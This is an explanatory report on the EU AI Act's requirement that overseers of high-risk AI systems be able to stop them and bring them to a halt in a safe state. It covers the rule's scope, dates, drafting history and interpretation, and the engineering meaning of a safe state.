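# Stop Buttons and Safe Halting for High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act

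## Which AI systems must have a stop, and from when?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and places light rules or none on most systems. The heaviest requirements fall on a group in between, the high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), the stop rule for short, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state. Factory machines have had emergency stops for decades. The Act extends the idea to a much wider range of systems, including software with no moving parts, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

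### A product law

The Act is modelled on EU product safety law, which also covers toys and lifts. Such laws put most of the burden on the product's maker, before anyone buys it. For AI, the maker is the provider. The current Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that sell into it.

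The provider of a high-risk system must build it to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight. The provider must then put the system through a conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether it meets those requirements, and supply instructions for use. National market surveillance authorities check compliance afterwards. In some cases the Commission's AI Office does so instead, mainly where one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

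The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act has no single word for these people, so this report calls them overseers. With CV-sorting software, the provider is the company that sells it, the deployer is the employer that runs it on applications, and the overseer is the recruiter the employer assigns to watch it. The software company must make it possible to stop the system, though the recruiter may be the one who presses the stop.

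### What Article 14 requires

The first of Article 14's five paragraphs requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build these measures into the system where technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

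The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies.
- They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.
- They must be able to interpret the output correctly.
- They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
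- The last item is the stop rule. In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Commission's web edition of the provision, overseers must be able "to intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system" or else to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the procedure must be one that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state".

That wording leaves room for dispute, and the Act does not define a safe state. The fifth paragraph covers only remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in some policing, migration, border control and asylum uses.

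In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change Article 14. Its list of changes skips from Article 11 to Article 17, and the European Commission's text as at 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to Article 14. The regulation affects the stop rule by changing the provisions that determine which products the rule covers and from what date.

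### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can become high-risk. One is the product route in Article 6(1), which has two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body examines it before it goes on sale. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives AI for robot-assisted surgery as an example.

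Much therefore depends on the definition of a safety component, which the 2026 amendment tightened. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Article 6(2) is the other route to high-risk status, and it does not require a physical product. Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, credit, policing and migration. A system is normally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of these uses. CV-sorting software for recruitment is the standard example. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise qualify, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The law firm Cooley points out that a provider relying on the exemption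 must still register the system in an EU database.

The intended purpose matters on both routes, and the provider both states that purpose and first judges whether the system is high-risk. The European Commission's draft would close at least part of the apparent loophole this creates. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose marketing promotes that use. For a general assistant that a company could use for hiring or credit decisions, this treatment of intended purpose may matter more than anything in Annex III.

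A system that falls under neither route does not have to meet a stop requirement, however capable it is. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two sections, and a product's place in one or the other determines whether the stop rule binds its maker directly.

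Medical devices are in Section A, along with toys and lifts. Article 14 applies as it stands to high-risk AI in these products. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. For example, a company that makes a surgical robot with an AI safety component will have to show in one procedure both that the robot meets medical device law and how an overseer can halt the AI safely.

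This could still change for some products. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary acts. These requirements include the stop rule in Article 14, so an existing rule in medical device law, for example, could replace it if the Commission finds the two equivalent.

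Cars, trains and aircraft are in Section B, as is machinery, which the 2026 amendment moved there from Section A. Article 14 does not apply directly to any of them. Only a handful of the Act's provisions do, mainly the classification rule, an article on real-world testing and a block of articles that amend the sectoral laws. Those amendments instruct the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components under, for example, vehicle or rail law. This is a fairly weak instruction, because the Commission must consider requiring a stop but does not have to require one. The stop rule will therefore apply to cars only if the Commission writes something like it into the rules for cars, in whatever form it chooses.

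The Annex I entry for aviation concerns drones and their parts, but the instruction to the Commission also covers AI safety components in other areas of aviation law. The European Parliament and Council added this instruction to seven more articles of the EU's aviation safety regulation in 2026.

### The dates

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. Under the original Act they would have applied from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in Annex I products. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

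| Example | Place in the Act | Does Article 14 apply directly? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-sorting software | Annex III | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | Annex I, Section A | Yes, within the device's own assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Annex I, Section B | No, machinery law is to reflect the requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, trains, aircraft | Annex I, Section B | No, only through sectoral rules | No fixed date for a stop |

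The table applies only to new high-risk systems. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley reads this rule as applying to product models rather than individual units, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays materially the same. Systems for public authorities are an exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. In the private sector, systems that were not designed with Article 14 in mind could lawfully remain in use for years after 2027.

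### Standards and guidance

Article 14 sets out the result required but not how to engineer it. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks one or more of three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to develop a standard. The Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats its product as compliant.

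The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, a limit that the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* restates for Articles 9 to 15. A provider may also ignore the standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that such a provider can interpret the legal text itself, using any books or legal opinions it likes, but does not get the presumption.

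Applying standards is less optional for some products. Certain Section A laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. For high-risk AI, Article 43(3) keeps that option only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's high-risk requirements, including oversight. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems whether or not they apply standards, but providers of biometric systems can do so only if they have applied such standards or specifications.

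There is no cited standard for human oversight yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management (the provider's internal procedures), appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development, including a draft standard on human oversight.

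The Commission's guidance is late as well. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), and it released a draft on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

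These guidelines also cover only whether a system is high-risk. In its May draft, the Commission promised separate guidelines on what a high-risk system must do. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue them for Articles 8 to 15 and for the duties of deployers, but sets no date. Related guidelines on how to apply the Act's requirements together with the product laws in Section A are due by 1 August 2027, only four months before the stop rule starts to apply to Annex III systems. Providers that want to design a stop before then have to start from the wording of Article 14(4)(e).

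## What do the words of the stop rule require?

The stop rule began as a question on a voluntary checklist and became law five years later. In between, drafters added the words "safe state" and removed an exception. The earlier versions are useful because the final sentence can be read in more than one way.

### From a checklist to a duty

The wording goes back to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group that the Commission had set up in 2018. The guidelines included a trial list of questions for organisations that build or use AI. One question was whether they had ensured a stop button or a procedure to safely abort an operation where needed. A follow-up question was whether the procedure would abort the process entirely, abort part of it, or delegate control to a human.

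In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on a possible AI law, with four examples of human oversight:

- A person approves an output before it takes effect, as with a refused claim for social security benefits.
- A person can review the output afterwards, as with a refused credit card.
- Designers build in limits, such as a driverless car that stops operating in poor visibility.
- A person watches the system and can deactivate it. Here the Commission pictured a driverless car with a stop button, for use when a human judges the car unsafe.

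The Commission added that the right type and degree of oversight would vary from case to case. At this stage a stop was one of several options, and the Commission's example was a moving machine of a kind that Article 14 now covers only indirectly.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's final checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (July 2020), kept the main question about a stop and dropped the follow-up.

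The European Commission's legislative proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), made the stop a general requirement. Overseers of any high-risk system would have to be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure, as appropriate to the circumstances. The expert group had asked about aborting an operation safely, but the Commission did not require the stop to be safe or specify what state the system should end up in.

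Parliament put it back in its June 2023 amendments, which passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's procedure summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament's version of the rule called for a procedure that lets the system halt in a safe state. That wording survived negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and is in the 2024 Act.

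### The exception that Parliament proposed

Parliament's version also ended with an exception that the final text lacks. The requirement would not have applied where human interference would increase the risks or, in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art, harm the system's performance.

The part about performance was very broad. The European Commission's proposal defined performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which a stopped system cannot do. On a literal reading, almost any provider could have relied on the exception. The reference to the state of the art would have narrowed it, though it is hard to say by how much. The part about risk was easier to defend, since some systems do become more dangerous when they stop.

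The deletion is weak evidence that lawmakers considered this excuse and rejected it, which would mean that a provider can no longer leave out a stop because stopping is risky. The Court of Justice does look at drafting history, although it interprets EU law mainly by its wording, context and purpose. But the negotiators met behind closed doors, and no recital explains the deletion.

The legislators may have dropped Parliament's exception because they found it unnecessary. A halt that makes matters worse is not a halt in a safe state, so the main clause already covers many of the same cases. The final text also requires the listed abilities to be "proportionate", a word missing from the 2021 version of the list, and a provider can still use that requirement to argue that a stop would do more harm than good. Parliament's exception would have released the provider from the stop requirement if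 stopping added risk, whereas under the Act added risk is first a reason to design a better halt.

Article 14(4) concerns what overseers are able to do, and other provisions govern when they have to act. The deletion therefore does not mean that an overseer must press the button when pressing it would hurt someone.

### What the phrases mean

The rule uses the verbs "intervene" or "interrupt", and intervening is the broader of the two. An overseer might slow a system down, take manual control, or hold back one action while the rest continue. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes control software that does the last of these for AI agents. It traces which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and lets the others go ahead. The 2019 follow-up question refers to partial aborts and handovers, which suggests that the experts had such measures in mind early on.

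The "or" between intervening in the system's operation and interrupting it with a stop could leave the choice to the provider or to the overseer. If the provider chooses, a system with a manual takeover and no stop would comply, but if the overseer chooses, the system must have both. The wording favours the overseer's choice because the rule lists what overseers must be "enabled" to do, just as a hotel that lets its guests pay by card or in cash has to accept both. However, this argument relies on ordinary English, and courts have to compare the Act's official language versions, which are all equally authentic. A provider that supplies both would satisfy either reading.

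The closing words about a safe halt appear to describe the stop button and the similar procedure, so they apply only when an overseer uses one of these to "interrupt" the system. On this reading, an overseer who only slows a system down does not have to bring it to a safe state, but the general aim in Article 14(2) of preventing or minimising risks still applies.

The words "similar procedure" mean that the rule doesn't require a physical button. In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reads the rule as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. On this reading, a menu command would be enough, and written instructions telling a recruiter how to disconnect the ranking software from the application portal might be too. But the procedure must still resemble a button, which the person standing next to it can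 use at once. A support request that the provider answers two days later has little in common with that. The rule is also about what the overseers themselves can do, so a stop that only the provider's engineers can trigger seems to fall short, even if it works perfectly.

The procedure must allow the system "to come to a halt", and the phrase sets no time limit. A robot arm that lowers its load before stopping fits the wording, as does a program that first finishes writing a record. AESIA is stricter and calls for "immediate deactivation". The two are compatible if "immediate" means that stopping must begin at once. If it means that everything must cease at once, immediate deactivation could conflict with a safe halt.

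The Act requires the AI system to halt, but not the activity around it. An employer can keep hiring with its ranking software switched off. The requirement is less clear for products. If AI controls part of a medical device, halting the AI may leave the rest of the device running, and the rule does not specify whether that is enough.

The Act does not define "safe state", though engineering standards do. "Safe" arguably includes safe for people's rights, because Article 14(4) implements the paragraphs before it, and Article 14(2) lists fundamental rights beside health and safety. If it meant only physical safety, the phrase would have almost no effect on software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, which rarely injures anyone physically. Against this reading, the Act usually names fundamental rights when it means them. AESIA does not explain the phrase.

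Scholars disagree about how precise the stop rule is. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the stop button "highly concrete" compared with the duty to make a system's limits understandable. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, complains that such provisions rarely specify who may stop a system, when they may do so, or what counts as a safe state. Both descriptions are fair, because the drafters specified the device but said little about what it must achieve.

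The Act partly specifies who may stop the system. It gives this power to the people whom the deployer assigns to oversight, but not to the patient or the job applicant. It also does not specify what happens after a stop, such as who may restart the system and on what evidence. This gap is common. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully covers how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, and when operation may resume.

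### Stopping the system and overriding an output

The stop rule overlaps with the item just before it, Article 14(4)(d), which covers not using the system and overriding or reversing its output. Their origins help to distinguish them. The 2020 checklist from the High-Level Expert Group on AI described an approach called human-in-command, which included the ability to decide when to use a system "in any particular situation" and to override its decisions. Item (d) uses nearly the same words. The stop button was a separate question on the checklist and became item (e).

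An override, covered by item (d), deals with one case. If a recruiter sees that the software has ranked a strong applicant near the bottom and moves her up, the software goes on ranking everyone else. But suppose the recruiter then notices that every applicant with a career break has dropped to the bottom. Correcting them one at a time would take days, and new applications would keep arriving, so the recruiter needs to halt the ranking itself, which item (e) covers.

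An overseer can only "reverse" an output whose effects are reversible. For agents that send emails to outsiders or move money, *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough where it cannot be undone and this leaves an unacceptable risk. The same holds for a drug dose. Overriding such systems after the event achieves little, so overseers have to rely more on being able to interrupt them.

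The two items are harder to tell apart when a person must approve every output. An overseer who refuses approval keeps the output from taking effect, and one who always refuses has in a sense stopped the system. How much a separate stop adds therefore depends on the kind of oversight one has in mind. AESIA usually recommends human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person validates each action of a high-risk system. It advises against letting the system act first and correcting it later, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo.

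*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) comes close to the opposite view. It defines an overseer as someone who monitors a running process and can step in, a role that does not require taking part in each decision. It argues that a person who approves everything by reflex provides no meaningful oversight, and that a well-designed system with a monitor outside the loop may protect people better. If that is right, the stop is one of the overseer's main tools, whereas on AESIA's view it is closer to a backup for when case-by-case approval has broken down.

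The second reading seems closer to the text. Neither the general duty in Article 14(1) nor the stop rule requires a human decision on every output. Lawmakers did want humans to confirm individual results in remote biometric identification, and they required this in a separate paragraph.

### Built in, or left to the deployer

Article 14(3) lets a provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer. Could a provider therefore ship a system without a stop and tell the deployer to arrange one?

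This would be sensible for some software. The deployer may control the server, the database and the connection through which the software sends its results, and cutting that connection could be the cleanest way to halt it. But Article 14(4) limits this option by requiring the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to interrupt it. An instruction to "ensure that the system can be stopped", without an explanation of how, would not enable them to do so. The provider would have to identify a workable procedure and check that it leads to a safe state.

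The words "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3) qualify only the duty to build a measure into the system, so they give no general permission to leave out a stop. A provider that cannot build a stop into its product still has to consider what the deployer could do instead.

Leaving the stop to the deployer has a practical weakness because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, the Act imposes only minimal obligations on deployers to put the measures into practice. AESIA's guide divides the work more firmly. The deployer chooses how much autonomy the system has, and the provider builds the technical mechanisms for that choice and describes in its manuals how the deployer can interrupt the system. An authority can easily check whether the manuals include this description, which makes it one of the more useful pieces of advice in the guide.

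How the parties divide the work also affects who takes the blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports the legal scholar Melanie Fink's analysis of Article 14, which warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs responsibility for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. Fink also sees an inverse relationship between the intensity of oversight and other safeguards. A stop button invites such blame, because after an accident anyone can say that the overseer should have pressed it. The Act gives the provider little support for this defence, because a stop button cannot replace the other high-risk requirements, such as accuracy and robustness. Article 14(2) directs oversight in particular at risks that persist after the provider has met those requirements.

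### Does every high-risk system need a stop?

All the items in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate". On a strict reading, every high-risk system needs a stop, and the phrase only lets its form vary, such as a red button for a robot or a menu command for a program. On a flexible reading, the phrase can also exempt a system from needing a stop.

AESIA takes the strict view that the system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy. It also mentions a business continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supports. Article 14 does not mention such a plan, but the addition makes sense, because an organisation that cannot work without its AI will be reluctant to turn it off. AESIA wrote the guide in December 2025 for participants in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme, and for others preparing to comply. The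 guide does not bind Spanish companies or courts in other countries. Its two worked examples, an insulin pump and a program for granting social aid, show a person validating individual outputs but not how anyone would deactivate the system.

Sterz and colleagues take the flexible view. They conclude that providers will not have to implement every measure in Article 14(4) fully in every system, and that which requirements apply depends on the individual case. They wrote shortly before the Act's formal adoption, but the stop rule they quote has the same wording as the one in force. Elsewhere, they compare a factory robot, which might need a stop button or manual control, with a tool that assesses university applications, where it might be enough that the overseer can overwrite or disregard the output and report problems to the provider. The comparison shows what the flexible reading would look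 like in practice, but they use it to illustrate their own theory of effective oversight, in which an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome. They do not present it as a finding about Article 14(4)(e).

CV-ranking software is similar to the admissions tool. One version might run only when a recruiter uploads a batch of applications and clicks a button, then return a ranked list and do nothing until the next click. Item (d) already covers a recruiter who distrusts the list, ignores it and stops using the software. The flexible reading gives a sensible answer here, since there is no operation to interrupt between clicks and a stop would add very little. The strict reading does no great harm either, because a setting that disables the ranking would take almost no effort to add.

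A different version scores each application as it arrives and automatically rejects those below a threshold. Nobody makes a decision between one rejection and the next, so the ability to disregard an output comes too late for many applicants. A provider would probably struggle to argue that a stop is inappropriate for this product or disproportionate in cost. Both versions have the same intended purpose and Annex III entry, so a system's category cannot by itself settle whether a stop is required. Whether the system keeps acting without a new human decision matters more.

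A similar distinction applies to insulin pumps. In AESIA's example, the system proposes a dose and the patient receives it only after a doctor approves or adjusts it, so the doctor can prevent harm by rejecting the proposal. If a pump's software instead adjusts the flow of insulin by itself day and night, someone must be able to interrupt the software when it goes wrong, but cutting off the insulin could injure the patient. Parliament's exception might have excused the maker from providing a stop. The final wording points to a stop that ends the automatic adjustment and leaves the patient on, for example, a fixed rate that a doctor has set in advance. The danger of stopping then determines how the pump halts, but it isn't a good reason for the maker to leave out the stop.

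The Act's scope rules give some support to the strict reading. The European Parliament's 2023 amendments would have treated Annex III systems as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk of harm, and Article 6(3) now exempts some low-risk uses. A provider whose system is still classed as high-risk will struggle to argue that it is too harmless to need a stop.

On balance, the flexible reading fits the words better, because "as appropriate and proportionate" governs the whole list and nothing in the stop rule exempts it from that qualification. But this reading leaves providers little room to omit a stop. The best case for omitting one is a system that does nothing between one human request and the next. A provider that makes this argument will have to defend it in the technical documentation, which must include an assessment of the oversight measures needed, so most will probably find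 it easier to add the stop.

Neither AESIA's guide nor the academic literature, which has little on this point, can settle the matter. Perez reviewed roughly 130 sources and found that they examine the human role in automated decisions but do not treat the stop itself as something for the law to design. These sources include Fink and an earlier article by Lena Enqvist on what human oversight means in the Act, when it applies and who carries it out. Harmonised standards will add detail, but Sterz and colleagues doubt that this will end the uncertainty. In a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether the particular design makes oversight effective, as Article 14(1) requires, and it may not accept a standard that misjudges this.

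## What is a safe state?

The Act does not define "safe state", so providers have to take its meaning from elsewhere. The obvious source is functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose malfunction could hurt people. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and several industries have their own versions.

### Definitions from safety engineering

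IEC 61508 defines a safe state as one in which the equipment under control has achieved safety. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the context and the current state of the art, so a safe state can still carry some risk. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, reproduces several of the standard's definitions.

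In IEC 61508, the equipment under control is the machine, plant or vehicle itself, separate from the control system. If an AI system runs a furnace, the furnace is what has to be safe, and a provider can't establish that by showing only that the AI has stopped.

The safe state also depends on the hazard. A safety function, such as an automatic shut-off, has to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". Closing a gas valve prevents an explosion, but in winter it may leave a hospital ward without heating. A provider therefore needs to list the hazards before it can name a safe state.

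According to Schneider Electric's glossary of safety terms, the process industry's version, IEC 61511, refers to the state of the process rather than the equipment. *What is Safe state?*, a post on the Instrumentation Tools engineers' forum, adds that in practice some processes are safe only while they keep running, and others have to pass through several intermediate states before they reach the final safe one. Perez treats this sequenced shutdown as a separate type of stop, more demanding than pressing the stop button beside an escalator.

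For road vehicles, ISO 26262 describes a safe state as an operating mode, after a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. The car may still be driving in that mode, with fewer functions. Railway signalling has a similar concept, which *safe fall-back state* (2017) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines as a safe state with reduced functionality that results from a safety reaction. But the ISO 26262 definition fits the stop rule poorly because it assumes a failure, and an overseer may want to stop a system that is working as designed, for instance when it meets a situation its designers did not foresee. The IEC 61508 definition does not assume a failure, which makes it the better model for Article 14.

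Automated driving has a third term, the minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering association, defines this as a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or the automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. (A later section covers the manoeuvre that gets the vehicle there.) The definition requires a reduction in risk but sets no fixed level, so a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night may qualify, though few people would call it safe. The Act requires a "safe" state, so a provider that offers only the least bad option available should expect to have to justify it.

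Despite these differences, the definitions support a common test. A safe state keeps the risk acceptable for the system and its surroundings together, the system can reach it from every state in which it operates, and it lasts without further action by the AI. The surroundings matter because a stationary car is safe in a car park but dangerous on a level crossing. None of the definitions explicitly requires the safe state to be reachable from every operating state, but this follows from the purpose of a safety function, because a shutdown that works only when the plant is cold, empty or slow gives no protection the rest of the time. The state must last without further action by the AI because an AI that has to keep balancing something after the stop has not really halted.

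### When "off" is safe

A bench saw passes this test when someone switches it off. The blade runs down within seconds and then stays still without anyone's help.

Some machines become dangerous when their power is cut. A scrapyard crane's electromagnet drops its load, and a drone in flight falls. The crane is in a safe state when its load is resting on the ground, and the drone when it has landed in a clear area. A hospital ventilator is a harder case because whether it can be safely switched off depends on who is in the room. A nurse at the bedside can keep the patient breathing by squeezing a hand-operated bag, but without that help the patient may die.

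The safe state can also change while the system is in use. Switching off a drone is safe before take-off but not in flight. The provider therefore has to name a safe state for each phase of operation, and the same stop command may have to do different things in different phases.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe design goes to a safe state when something in it breaks. One common way to do this is de-energise-to-trip, where the hazardous process stops if it loses power. In a gas burner, for example, an electric current can hold the fuel valve open against a spring. Pressing a stop button in the same circuit interrupts the current, and the spring closes the valve. A blown fuse or a severed cable has the same effect, so the stop does not depend on a signal reaching the valve.

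A de-energise-to-trip circuit causes unnecessary stops. Every loose connection shuts the burner down, and staff who get tired of this may be tempted to bypass the circuit. Where a false stop is dangerous, engineers sometimes choose the opposite design, energise-to-trip. For example, a system that floods a room with fire-suppressing gas should not go off because of a power cut. But a flat battery can then disable the system without anyone noticing, so the designers have to monitor the circuit and its power supply.

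Software can imitate the spring-loaded valve. A provider could give the AI a permission to act that expires after a few seconds unless the overseer's console renews it, so the AI stops if the connection breaks.

Fail-operational design is for systems that cannot reach a safe state immediately. A car's electronic steering cannot safely shut down at motorway speed, and neither can an airliner's flight controls in the air. These systems use redundancy to keep working after a fault. If two channels disagree, the system can detect a fault but cannot tell which channel is wrong. A third channel lets it follow the majority. The backup usually has to work only until the vehicle reaches a safe state, for example when the car has parked or the aircraft has landed.

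In a system of this kind, the overseer's stop would halt the AI and pass its function to another controller. Halting only the AI is enough under the engineering definitions if the device is in a safe state without it. The crane magnet's current must therefore stay on until something other than the AI has lowered the load.

### Is there time to press the button?

A stop also has to be fast enough. In simplified form, the condition is:

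**time to detect + time to react < time until the fault becomes a hazard**

The reaction time runs from detection to the safe state and includes the human decision, the button press and the physical stop. ISO 26262 calls the time available the fault-tolerant time interval, and process engineers call it the process safety time.

Suppose an AI system keeps a tank of liquid at 60 °C, and the liquid becomes dangerous at 90 °C. A fault leaves the heater on at full power, which warms the liquid by 1 °C a minute, so it would reach 90 °C in 30 minutes. An alarm sounds at 70 °C, after 10 minutes. The operator needs 5 minutes to read the alarm, check it and press the stop, and heat left in the heater then warms the liquid for another 2 minutes. The temperature peaks at about 77 °C, 17 minutes after the fault.

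Suppose a fault sends a robot arm towards a worker 0.9 metres away at 1.5 metres per second (all figures here are illustrative). The arm would reach the worker in 0.6 seconds. An operator might take half a second to notice the movement and another second to press the button, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to brake. The arm would hit the worker before the operator pressed the button. An automatic stop, using a scanner that detects the worker in the arm's path within 0.1 seconds and triggers the brake almost at once, could halt the arm in about 0.4 seconds.

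| | Tank, human stop | Robot arm, human stop | Robot arm, automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until hazard | 30 min | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Detection | 10 min | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Decision and button | 5 min | 1 s | None |
| Physical stopping | 2 min | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 17 min | 1.8 s | 0.4 s |
| In time? | Yes | No | Yes |

A better button would not save the worker, because even an operator who already had a finger on it, noticed the fault and pressed within half a second would need 0.8 seconds in total. The button is still useful for faults that develop slowly and for keeping the arm still after it stops, but it cannot be the main protection against this hazard.

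In the tank example, if the only operator is in another building and needs 20 minutes to respond instead of 5, the total rises to 32 minutes and the stop comes too late. The deployer decides how many people are on shift and where they sit, so a stop that met the condition in the provider's tests may not meet it in use. A provider that relies on a human stop should therefore state in its instructions how quickly someone must respond. It should also base its calculations on a slow operator, worn brakes and the fastest fault it considers credible, rather than on averages.

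The Act covers automatic stops outside Article 14. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and mentions "fail-safe plans", which recital 75 describes as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when anomalies occur or when it leaves predetermined limits. For a fast process, a provider needs both an automatic stop to prevent injury and a stop for the overseer, because Article 14(4)(e) calls for one and designers cannot foresee every fault.

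### What a controller has to settle

Many AI systems in products depend on an embedded controller, a small computer inside the device that drives its moving or heating parts. A controller cannot carry out the instruction "go to a safe state", so the designer has to break it down into steps that the controller can carry out. Suppose an AI system regulates the temperature of an incubator for newborn babies, and a nurse presses the stop button.

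Every heater, valve and motor needs a defined setting in the safe state. Holding the last setting can be unsafe, because that setting may be the reason for the stop. In the incubator, the fan should keep running while a simple thermostat takes over the heater at a temperature that staff chose beforehand. If the thermostat also fails, the heater should switch off and an alarm should sound. This second state is safe only for a short time, because the baby will cool down.

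**Stored energy.** Cutting the power does not remove the energy already in the device. The incubator's heating element stays hot, which is one reason to leave the fan on. In other devices, the energy may be stored in compressed air, a charged capacitor, a spinning wheel or a raised load. The controller or a mechanical part has to release that energy or hold it securely.

**Memory and logs.** A power cut during a write can corrupt a file, so designers use operations that either finish completely or change nothing. The controller should also keep its recent readings and commands and the time of the stop, to help investigators learn why the nurse pressed the button. It is better to save these continuously, because a failing controller may not be able to save them once the stop arrives.

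**Communication.** After the controller stops, other devices may keep using the last value it sent. A screen at the nurses' station that still shows 36 °C an hour later would hide the problem. The controller should signal that it has stopped and mark its data as out of date. Receiving devices also need their own time limit on old data, because a controller that has failed completely can't send a signal.

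After a stop, the AI should not restart merely because the power has come back or someone has released the button. A person should first check that the cause of the stop is gone, and the AI needs new measurements of its surroundings because the old ones predate the stop. If the system learns during use, the provider has to decide whether it restarts with what it had learned before the stop or with an earlier version that is known to work.

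The stop rule includes none of these details, but a provider that leaves them undecided has not designed a halt in a safe state. For each one, the designer also has to consider what happens if the AI software has crashed.

### What the standards for AI add

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, is the standard closest in subject to the stop rule. It covers how a human or machine controller outside the AI can intervene in the AI's functioning, and describes this ability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

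TS 8200 has a broader definition of a safe state than those above. The state must neither have nor lead to "unwanted consequences or loss of control". IEC 61508 defines harm as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Unfairly rejecting a job applicant is an unwanted consequence but not harm under that definition, so TS 8200 better fits the Act's concern with fundamental rights.

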